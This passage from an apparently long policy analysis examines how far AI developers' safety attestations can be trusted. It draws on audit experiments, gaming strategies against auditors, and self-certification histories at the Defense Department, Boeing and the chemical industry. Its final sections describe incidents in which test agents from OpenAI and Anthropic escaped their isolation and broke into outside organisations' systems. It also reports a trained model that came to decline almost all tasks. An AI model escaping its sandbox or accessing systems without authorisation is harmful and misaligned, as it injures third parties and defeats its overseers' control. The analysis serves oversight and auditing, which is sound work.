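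A simpler game shows the likely reason. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) reports an experiment in which 25 pairs of people played matching pennies. One player wins if the two choices match, and the other wins if they differ. As in the inspection game, the only equilibrium has both sides choosing at random. When one of the first player's prizes was raised from 80 cents to $3.20, that player should still have chosen each option half the time in equilibrium, because the opponent could exploit any other split. But 96% chose the option that could win the larger prize. Of their opponents, 84% chose the option that would deny it to them, close to the predicted 87.5%.

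People seem to respond directly to their own rewards, even when a perfectly strategic player would not. Economists can model this by assuming players usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and make larger mistakes less often. In the inspection game from the last section, suppose each side's odds of choosing an action are e raised to that action's payoff advantage. With a penalty of 20, the developer then shirks 7.6% of the time and the regulator audits 32% of the time. Doubling the penalty reduces shirking to 4.8% and audits to 17%. The exact figures depend on how error-prone the players are, but the direction matches Rauhut's results.

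*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for people whom inspectors caught breaking a standard with bonuses for people found to be complying. In theory, fines should reduce violations and bonuses should increase them, because inspectors who have to pay bonuses have less reason to inspect. Fines did reduce violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted. A regulator that rewards developers for passing audits therefore probably won't increase violations as much as theory suggests.

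These results suggest that penalties are more useful against shirking than the theory implied. But if higher penalties also lead to fewer audits, the regulator will take longer to discover which developers cannot enforce their safeguards.

Laboratory participants play for small sums, often for about an hour, and can comply by choosing to. An AI company has lawyers, far more money at stake and time to study the regulator's habits, so it may behave more like the strategic player in the theory than the participants do.

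### Simulated audits of AI

Few comparable experiments involve AI companies, so researchers have turned to simulations. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure in each of twelve rounds to an auditor who checks only some of them. Burnat and Davidson programmed five ways to cheat, including reporting old figures, picking the best of five estimates, and adding five percentage points to the true figure, and tested each against five audit policies.

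A company can hide an exaggeration by reporting on few cases, because the auditor allows more room for chance in small samples. Suppose a filter blocks 39% of some category of requests, but the company reports 44%. If the report covers 1,000 requests, the auditor accepts a gap of about 3 points and notices the exaggeration. If it covers only 100, the auditor accepts a gap of nearly 10 points and misses the exaggeration. Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to flag any report based on fewer than 500 cases. The simulated company also left most of the population out of its report, so a relying party should ask who chose the cases as well as how many there were.

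A company can also report honestly when an audit is due and exaggerate the rest of the time. This also defeats an auditor who plans to step up checks after finding a discrepancy, because the scheduled audits never find one. A secret random schedule solves the problem. If the auditor picks four of twelve rounds at random and the company picks four in which to be honest, the chance that they pick the same four is 1 in 495.

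These results show that certain audit rules have loopholes, but not how often real companies would use them. Burnat and Davidson chose the cheating strategies themselves, gave neither side any payoffs, and say they did not fit the numbers to the behaviour of real platforms. Their auditor also learns the exact truth whenever it checks, which no auditor of a biology filter could do.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, a news outlet and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models play the organisations and decide each month how to spend money or whether to intervene. The study compares public benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) with benchmarks whose questions and scoring weights the evaluator keeps private. Keeping them private narrowed the gap between scores and customer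 satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, so private tests did not always prevent misleading scores in this simulation.

The study doesn't test what happens when developers pay their auditors. Bova and colleagues' simulations, described in the last section, address auditors' pay, but with much simpler actors. Dave and colleagues present their model as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions. They set many of its values by hand, and they cite research suggesting that language models vary less in their behavior than the people they simulate. A simulation is an inexpensive way to rule out a badly designed audit scheme, but a relying party should give it much less weight than the trial in Gujarat, where researchers measured real pollution.

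### Reporters who may be unable to comply

The field experiments are good evidence that auditors become more honest when the audited company controls neither their appointment nor their pay, and that people misreport less when someone else holds the same information. They provide much less evidence about failures that nobody intended. Some plants in Gujarat may have stayed just above the limit because they lacked the equipment or skill to get below it. The trial can't distinguish them from plants whose operators could have complied cheaply but saw no reason to, because it changed the auditors' incentives but not the plants' abilities. The laboratory games and Burnat and Davidson's simulation don't cover unintended failures either, because the reporter knows the truth and can always report it.

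The closest thing to an exception comes from training AI models. In a small demonstration, Agarwal and colleagues gave one program tasks of varying difficulty and a rough indication of its chance of success. It could attempt or decline each task, and a second program, the checker, could flag its answers as wrong. A correct answer scored 1, a caught error 0.5, declining 0.1 and a missed error −1. With no checker, attempting a task is better than declining only if the chance of success is above 55%. With a perfect checker, attempting is always better, because even a caught error scores more than declining.

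The scores mainly rank outcomes, but the same reasoning applies to developers that are unsure of their safeguards. A relying party can encourage these developers to apply if it has an accurate audit, but without one it should want them to admit their doubts and not apply. Penalties for error can also be too harsh. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a larger model on programming problems without a checker, it ended up declining almost all of them.

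It is not known whether companies would react the same way. Researchers could test this directly by giving a random half of developers extra monitoring staff or better tools, keeping the penalties the same for everyone, and comparing each developer's attestations with an independent check. If the extra help reduced false attestations, lack of capacity would be at least part of the cause.

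## What happened when other industries accepted self-certification

Researchers have yet to test this experimentally, but investigators have examined many organisations that vouched for their own safety or security. Some appear to have lied, some couldn't do what they had promised, and in many cases nobody established which. Brundage and colleagues call the record of companies "grading their own homework" checkered, which is fair.

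### Defence contractors' cybersecurity

The US Department of Defense buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which keep sensitive but unclassified material, such as engineering drawings, on their own computers. According to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency, the department has required contractors that hold this "controlled unclassified information" to meet 110 security requirements since 2016. Contractors mostly certified their own compliance, which made them eligible for contracts involving such material.

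The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) examined nine contractors from a pool of 12,075 and found deficiencies at all nine, including weak passwords, unrepaired network vulnerabilities and missing multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The auditors did not choose the nine at random, so the results can't be used to calculate a failure rate for the whole pool. They also found that the department's contracting offices had no process for verifying a contractor's security before awarding a contract.

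The audit summary did not sort the failures by cause. Any company can set its accounts to lock after a few wrong passwords, so some of the failures look like neglect. Other requirements, such as finding and repairing vulnerabilities, take skilled staff. The department also often failed to mark the documents that needed protection, which made compliance harder. PubKGroup's *DoD Itself Not Meeting CMMC Standards* relays a GAO finding that the department's own systems met only 78% of the same requirements. The department had no contract to lose, so this suggests that at least some of the requirements are hard to meet.

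Other cases look more like dishonesty. In November 2026 the aerospace contractor ILC Dover and an affiliate agreed to pay $13 million to settle Department of Justice claims under the False Claims Act (Legal 500, *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors*, 2026). The government alleged that between 2018 and 2024 the companies billed it despite knowing they had not met the security requirements, and that they submitted inaccurate assessments. It did not allege that anyone had broken into their systems. Because the case was settled, these remain allegations. The Act also covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a contractor can't protect itself by avoiding tests that might bring bad news. A contractor that made an honest mistake despite taking care would not be liable.

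Contractors may also not know how secure they are. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports on a survey by CyberSheath. Contractors' self-assessed scores had reached a record high, while their confidence that the scores were accurate had fallen by 24 percentage points. CyberSheath sells compliance services, so it benefits from such doubts, but contractors have little reason to invent doubts about their own scores.

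### The move to outside assessors, and the pause

The department responded to the 2019 audit by creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme in 2020. Holland & Knight's *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* (2023) notes that the inspector general's recommendations to check contractors' compliance were among those still open in October 2023, some of which had been open for more than 1,500 days. Small businesses, which make up about three quarters of the department's suppliers, objected to the cost of outside assessments, and the department simplified the programme. The rule it completed in 2024 requires stricter checks for more sensitive information.

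| Information the contractor handles | Check under the 2024 rule | Check during the 2026 pause |
|---|---|---|
| Basic contract information | Self-assessment every year against 15 requirements | The same |
| Controlled information unrelated to defence | Self-assessment every three years against 110 requirements | The same |
| Controlled information related to defence | Private assessor every three years | Self-assessment, with government checks on selected contractors |
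| Critical controlled information | Government assessors every three years, with 24 extra requirements | Self-assessment against the 110, with no new mandatory government assessment |

Self-assessments became a condition of new contracts in November 2025, and the outside assessments were due to begin a year later. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended them. In its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), it blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" that it said were driving innovative companies out of defence work. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, added in *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) that there were too few assessors to meet the deadline.

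The shortage was real and fairly predictable. ExecutiveGov counted 92 authorised assessment organisations in December 2025. If just 20,000 contractors needed an assessment every three years, each organisation would have to complete more than 70 a year. GAO had warned in March 2026 that the department had no documented plan for such a shortage. The assessors' quality was also uncertain. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the department had no process to ensure that only qualified organisations received authorisation. Contractors would also have hired and paid their own assessors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reforms there.

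The cost argument for self-assessment is weaker than it looks. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*, the department cited estimates of $593,800 for a small business that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two figures are comparable, self-assessment would save about a third of the expense. A company could save much more than that only by doing less of the security work, which an outside assessor might have noticed. Davies also objected that compliance is not the same as security, because an assessment shows only how things stand on one day. That is true, but it applies at least as much to a self-assessment.

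In September 2026 the department ordered its contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from contracts. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force later outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme. This pause was still in place on 18 November, when a House subcommittee heard from small contractors. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, one witness, who runs a five-person company, had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, an assessment and any repairs. He argued against lowering the standard and wanted the department to mark sensitive information more clearly, so that fewer companies would have to meet the standard.

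For now, the department lets nearly all contractors assess themselves on new contracts. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) explains that they must still meet the 110 requirements, post their scores and affirm their compliance every year. Larger contractors can also demand outside assessments from their suppliers. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that only 23% of these larger contractors said they were relaxing their demands, in a survey by Redspin, itself an assessor.

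Some evidence suggests that outside assessors find problems that contractors miss. MeriTalk reports that among surveyed contractors that had undergone an outside assessment, 63% said they had passed at the first attempt. More than a third apparently had not, although 97% of the group had paid for help to prepare. These were probably among the more diligent companies, since they were assessed before most contracts required it. When the department went back to relying on self-assessments, it cited no evidence that they had become accurate. It did so because checking was expensive and there were too few people to do it, and an AI regulator could easily face the same constraints.

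### Software suppliers and an insurer's client

The US government tried a simpler kind of attestation with its software suppliers. In 2020 it discovered that hackers had entered federal networks through an update to SolarWinds software. A presidential order on software security followed, and in March 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published its *Secure Software Development Attestation Form*. A supplier's chief executive, or someone acting for them, signed the form to confirm that the company followed certain practices, such as building software in a secure environment and scanning it for vulnerabilities. Federal agencies could then use the product.

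AI attestations could usefully copy one feature of the form. A supplier that couldn't confirm a practice could say so, describe how it was limiting the risk, and submit a dated plan to fix the problem. The agency could then ask permission to keep using the software in the meantime. An honest supplier therefore had an alternative to signing a false statement or losing its customer.

But the scheme didn't show how many of the signed statements were true. Agencies could ask for supporting documents, but the form didn't require any. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the cybersecurity agency to start checking a sample of attestations against evidence, and President Trump cancelled that plan in June. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement to collect the form, saying it was burdensome and put compliance ahead of security. Individual agencies may still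 ask for the form.

The insurer Travelers learned that a customer's security attestation was false, but only after criminals had attacked the customer. International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer, had applied to Travelers for insurance against cyberattacks. Its application, which its chief executive signed, stated that the company used multi-factor authentication for remote and administrative access. The policy began in April 2022, and the company suffered a ransomware attack in May. Travelers investigated and concluded that the company used multi-factor authentication only for its firewall, not for its servers or other systems. Travelers sued in July to cancel the policy, and the company agreed within about two months.

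The case doesn't show whether the people who signed were lying. They may have thought that protecting the firewall was enough, or relied on a technician who thought so. This matters less under Illinois law, which lets an insurer cancel a policy over a false statement that materially affected its decision to offer cover, even if the applicant didn't intend to deceive. That gives applicants a reason to check before they sign, which a rule against only deliberate lies would not.

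Travelers could accept the attestation without checking it because it could limit its own loss by canceling the policy later. Few relying parties can do this. A cloud marketplace can remove a model after its biology filter fails, but it can't undo an attack that has already happened. Cancellation also doesn't protect people outside the contract. If the attack on International Control Services had exposed its customers' data, canceling the company's insurance would have left those customers worse off.

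### Aircraft that Boeing helped to certify

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do much of its certification work. At Boeing, selected employees checked parts of a design against the FAA's rules and signed findings of compliance on the agency's behalf, and these attestations helped new aircraft get permission to carry passengers. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees. The agency delegated more of the work on the 737 MAX as the project went on.

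The 737 MAX had a new flight-control system, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Investigators found both concealment and error. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of a US House committee, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed a response within about four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the session, but none told the agency. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived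 the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury later acquitted him.

Much of the failure could have happened without anyone lying. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that the documents given to the FAA didn't keep up with the changes. The panel also thought that neither Boeing nor the FAA had properly tested the assumptions about how pilots would react. An employee who believed pilots would respond within four seconds could therefore have signed, in good faith, a finding that was badly wrong.

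Pressure from managers may explain some failures that are neither lies nor honest errors. The House committee obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and about 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A capable, honest engineer in that position might still not raise a problem.

The FAA never withdrew Boeing's delegation completely. It took back particular powers, as the table shows, while Congress changed the rules for all manufacturers.

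| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | The FAA takes back the power to issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX |
| December 2020 | Congress requires the FAA to approve each employee who acts for it, and to review assumptions about pilots before delegating findings on critical systems |
| February 2022 | The FAA takes back final certificates for the 787 as well, after production defects |
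| June 2022 | The FAA renews Boeing's delegation for three years instead of the five it had asked for |
| January 2024 | The FAA stops Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production after a panel blows off an aircraft in flight |
| September 2025 | The FAA lets Boeing issue final certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks |
| October 2025 | The FAA raises the limit on 737 MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 42 |

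In 2019 the FAA announced that it would issue the final certificates itself until it was confident in Boeing's quality control. Almost six years later, after reviewing Boeing's production quality, it let Boeing issue some of them again. Dividing the work by week lets Boeing deliver aircraft faster, gives FAA inspectors more time to watch the factory, and lets the agency compare aircraft from its own weeks with aircraft from Boeing's. However, Boeing knows in advance whose week it is, and Burnat and Davidson's simulations suggest that a random schedule would be harder to exploit.

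The FAA's staged approach also has a limit that applies to AI. A final certificate confirms that one aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The MCAS failure was in the design, so six years of well-built aircraft would be little evidence of whether Boeing could be trusted with the next flight-control system. A relying party that restores a developer's access step by step should likewise base each step on evidence about the power it is returning. A year of accurate reports about uptime or billing, for example, would not justify accepting the developer's word about a biology filter.

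Some investigators of the 737 MAX blamed delegation, but a special committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA should improve it rather than abandon it. The FAA had delegated most certification work for decades because doing it all itself would have required far more engineers and slowed every new aircraft. American passenger airlines also had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, but pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit, and both 737 MAX crashes happened abroad during that period.

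### Schemes that never made the news

People investigated the Boeing and Travelers cases because something had gone wrong. When self-certification works, there is no scandal to investigate, so cases like these can make it look less reliable than it is. Suppose 100 industries certify themselves and five have disasters. Someone who reads only the five official inquiries would see self-certification fail every time, even though 95 of the industries had no disaster. Few people outside the car industry know that American carmakers have certified their own vehicles against federal safety standards since the late 1960s. They can sell a new model without waiting for approval, and the regulator later buys some cars from dealers and tests them.

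The opposite error is also possible, because some of the 95 quiet industries may have failures that nobody has noticed. Auditors found deficiencies at the nine defence contractors without waiting for a public disaster. To avoid both errors, researchers need data on every company in an industry, including those that made no promises.

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's main trade association made its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care. Members committed to codes of good practice and reported on their own progress. In return, they could present themselves to regulators and neighbours as responsible companies. For more than a decade, the programme had no outside verification and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

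*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, using data on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. It compared the toxic emissions that American factories must report each year across facilities of similar size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the program. The study found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster, and some of its estimates suggest that members improved more slowly than non-members. Factories estimate these emissions themselves, so the study could not rule out misreporting by either group.

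A later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, was designed to make a fairer comparison and found worse results. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% on average, while plants in general were cutting theirs by about 4% a year. Members may have felt that the programme's reputation protected them from scrutiny.

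But the best evidence in the programme's favour comes from the same two economists. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A likely reason it worked better for accidents than for emissions is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and attracts public attention, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions and may never notice. If so, self-regulation should work better at preventing an AI developer's outages than at preventing strangers from misusing its model.

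The threat of expulsion may also change who joins. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared programmes run by four trade associations. Heavier polluters tended to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, but a forestry programme that expelled members for breaking its rules tended to attract cleaner companies. In the 2000s, the chemical association began requiring members to have independent auditors certify their management systems.

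Government surveillance also seems to affect whether companies keep promises to police themselves. In 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted a policy that let companies receive lower penalties if they reported their own violations and made such a promise. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to see which of them kept it. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of compliance.

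The study could not establish whether the facilities with poor records were unwilling or unable to improve. Either way, a relying party should give less weight to promises from a developer that has already broken some, or that made them only when a regulator was about to act. The facilities weren't randomly assigned to heavy inspection, so part of the apparent effect could have other causes.

Toffel and Short's later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), was more encouraging. It found that companies that voluntarily disclosed violations went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted inspections away from these companies, which Toffel and Short thought the improvement justified. A developer that reports a leak in its own filter may similarly deserve more trust than one that has never reported any. But the earlier study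 suggests that inspections help companies keep their promises, so a regulator that rewards disclosure with fewer inspections should probably not stop them altogether.

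## What the public record shows about AI developers' promises and failures

The studies of Responsible Care could compare companies because American factories have to report their emissions. Nobody publishes comparable figures on how often AI safeguards fail, so outsiders depend heavily on what developers publish. That includes the safety frameworks in which developers make promises and, in 2026, several detailed accounts of failures.

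### How safety frameworks change

A cloud marketplace that relies on a developer's safety framework this year may find different promises in it next year. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often developers change these promises without telling readers. Zhu collected nearly every public version of the safety frameworks from the twelve developers that have one, and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven of them. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

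Developers published accounts of eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Readers could not have identified 252 of those changes (64%) from the accounts. The accounts mentioned the type of commitment involved in 134 of the 252, but gave no indication of the other 118. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

Excluding new commitments, three quarters of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers failed to identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind originally illustrated its threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. The revised threshold mentions only "historical rates", but the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

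Zhu does not conclude that developers meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about new commitments. The percentages depend on difficult judgements. No other person independently classified the changes, and the models that helped classify them and checked the results were versions of Claude, which Anthropic makes. Two of the checking models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change. Counting changed sections instead of changed commitments lowers the 64% to 49%. The finding that developers are quieter about weakening their commitments seems more reliable, because it held in seven of the eight revisions.

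A relying party can protect itself with fairly little effort by saving the text it relied on and comparing it with each new version. Noting the version number isn't enough, because Zhu found nine cases in which a developer changed a file's text but kept its web address or version label. Two of these changes were material.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic made the largest revision to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 added one. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes marked-up copies showing every edit, and it has done so for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one. Anthropic's account of the revision did not identify 58 of the changes, and it did not mention 27 of those even in general terms. One of the 27 removed a commitment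 to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

The best-known change, which Anthropic made publicly, was to its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be no safer.

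A pledge to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, because a developer with a comfortable lead gives up little by pausing and might do so without a pledge. The new condition therefore removes the pledge in the situation where outsiders had most reason to want it. Downs and colleagues made a similar point about treaties, which states tend to keep as long as they give up little by complying.

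If Anthropic no longer expected to keep the pledge, withdrawing it openly was better than leaving it in place for others to rely on. Anthropic has since said that it supports a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing AI development, which is consistent with its argument that one developer pausing alone achieves little. But an insurer that set its prices in 2025 on the assumption that Anthropic would pause had no way to hold the company to the promise. A relying party should treat such a pledge as a statement of the developer's current intentions, unless a contract or law stops the developer from changing it.

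Anthropic now also publishes some of its plans as goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and notes that many will need large efforts across the company. Outsiders can use these goals to follow a developer's progress, but a developer that misses one hasn't necessarily broken a promise.

### Scores for keeping promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company's publicly disclosed behaviour against a detailed rubric. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use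 to run it without its safeguards. The average score for that commitment was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

The scores indicate how much a relying party can learn from public documents, but they are a poor guide to how well a company can enforce its safeguards. A company with excellent security for its weights would score zero if it never described that security, while one with mediocre security could score well by describing it thoroughly.

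Zhu's study has a related limitation, which is that changes to a framework's text may not match changes in the safeguards themselves. A developer could weaken its framework while improving its safeguards, or leave the text unchanged while its filter let through more of what it should block. Comparisons can also be unfair to developers that publish more, because the share of changes that a developer's account fails to identify can be calculated only if there is an account. xAI alone gave no account of its changes, so its four revisions have no rate and a ranking by this measure would leave it out.

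### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The failures of 2026 provide better evidence about developers' ability to enforce their safeguards. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. It relied instead on isolating the models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test environment was meant to be separate from both the public internet and the company's internal infrastructure.

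The agents got past that isolation. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the agents did this because they were trying to complete their tests. The report also describes two months of earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents leave one another messages on an internal service, and some reach the internet | An internal team observes both |
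| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a test and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents makes the service unavailable | Staff discover the compromise, rebuild the service and resume the tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't detect the break-in |
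| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI agent | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19–21 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems | A new alert leads staff to connect OpenAI's agents to the attack on 20 July. OpenAI announces this the next day |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents nine days after the break-in began and seven days after it ended, and told the public a day later. OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection, because the alert on 19 July came from agent activity inside its own systems that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face.

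OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) goes further, saying that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The monitoring tool worked in June, but the staff who handled its alert underestimated the danger. One team had seen agents using a message board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand its significance. An executive who attested in June that test agents could not reach the internet might therefore have been sincere, even though colleagues had watched agents do so. Boeing had a similar problem with MCAS: employees who knew about the alarming simulator session didn't tell the FAA.

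The repair in early July is also a reason for caution about attestations that a problem has been fixed. Soon after OpenAI rebuilt the service, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but agents got out again less than two days later. By the formula used earlier for clean tests, three failed attempts, if independent, would rule out only a success rate above about 63%, with 95% confidence.

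### Anthropic's tests and filters

When OpenAI went public on 21 July, Anthropic did not know that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems. It began reviewing its cybersecurity tests two days later. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The incidents affected three organisations, and the earliest occurred in April.

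In its instructions for each test, Anthropic stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic believed this, but the internet connection had been open from the start because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. This is an unusually clear case of a developer making a false statement about a safeguard in good faith.

Nobody noticed the incidents for about three months. Anthropic and Irregular didn't know about the open connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. Once Anthropic started looking, it found all three incidents within a day. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, wrote in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever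 have caught the incidents. That seems fair, although Anthropic's records contained the evidence. Anthropic says that checking the internet connections beforehand, monitoring the tests as they ran, or reviewing the transcripts more thoroughly could have helped.

A random check of 1,000 transcripts would have missed all six runs about 96% of the time, because there were 141,006 runs in total. If a developer attests that it "regularly reviews" its test records, it should therefore state how many it reviews and how it chooses them.

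Anthropic also maintains a public page on how it meets its voluntary commitments. The July update is dated 23 July, the day the review began. The page covered Anthropic's policies and practices, but not the break-ins that Anthropic did not confirm until the next day.

A third failure involved the kind of safeguard that matters most to the marketplace in the running example. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with contractors until April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document in which Anthropic disclosed the gap, says the company hadn't noticed it earlier.

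Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous users to want a biological weapon. But even if only one in ten million of the 133 million unfiltered conversations involved a dangerous request, there would have been about 13 such conversations. An attestation that Anthropic's models had biological safeguards would have been accurate for customers covered by the filters but wrong for the contractors. Even thorough testing of the filter on the public route would not have revealed the gap, so a relying party should ask for a list of every route into a model and evidence that the filter runs on each one.

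Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August 2026, about four months after it ended. Part of the delay between a failure and its disclosure is the time the developer takes to discover the failure, which depends mostly on its enforcement capacity. The rest is the time it then takes to tell others, which depends more on its willingness to be open, though it may also need time to investigate and to warn victims.

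### Delay as a measure of enforcement capacity

A developer cannot truthfully attest that no failure has occurred if it would not yet have noticed one. Suppose a developer averages one serious failure a month, at random times, and takes nine days to discover each, as OpenAI did with the attack on Hugging Face. When it signs an attestation, it will have an average of 0.3 undiscovered failures and about a 74% chance of having none. If it takes three months, as Anthropic did with its earliest incident, the average rises to three and the chance of having none falls to about 5%. The failure rate is invented, but the calculation shows how much a developer's knowledge of its own safeguards can depend on how quickly it finds problems.

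If a developer usually takes three months to discover a failure, a report of no known incidents this quarter is hardly evidence that its safeguards worked. A clean record for the same quarter a year ago is stronger evidence, because any failures would probably have been discovered by now.

These figures shouldn't be used to rank the two companies, because OpenAI's agents attacked a victim that noticed and went public, whereas Anthropic's incidents were quieter. The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. OpenAI's was nine days counted from the attack, but 55 days counted from 26 May, when agents had already gained unauthorised internet access. A relying party should ask for three dates: when the first evidence appeared in the developer's logs, when an employee first saw it, and when someone with the authority to stop the activity understood it. Most of OpenAI's delay came after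 an employee had seen the problem.

Known delays are also biased downwards, because they include only the failures that somebody eventually discovered. Anthropic's three months would have been longer if OpenAI had not gone public. An outsider could avoid this bias by running drills, staging harmless breaches at random times without warning the developer's monitoring staff, and recording how long the staff take to discover each breach and which ones they miss. These drills would apply Kaur's positive control to an organisation instead of a model. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work, which is a step in this direction, though a developer that designs its own drills may leave out the failures it hasn't thought of.

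OpenAI has also made its plans for detecting problems specific enough to check. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be true, but a monitor that a company deploys after studying an incident should be good at catching that incident, and its performance on a new kind of failure is harder to predict.

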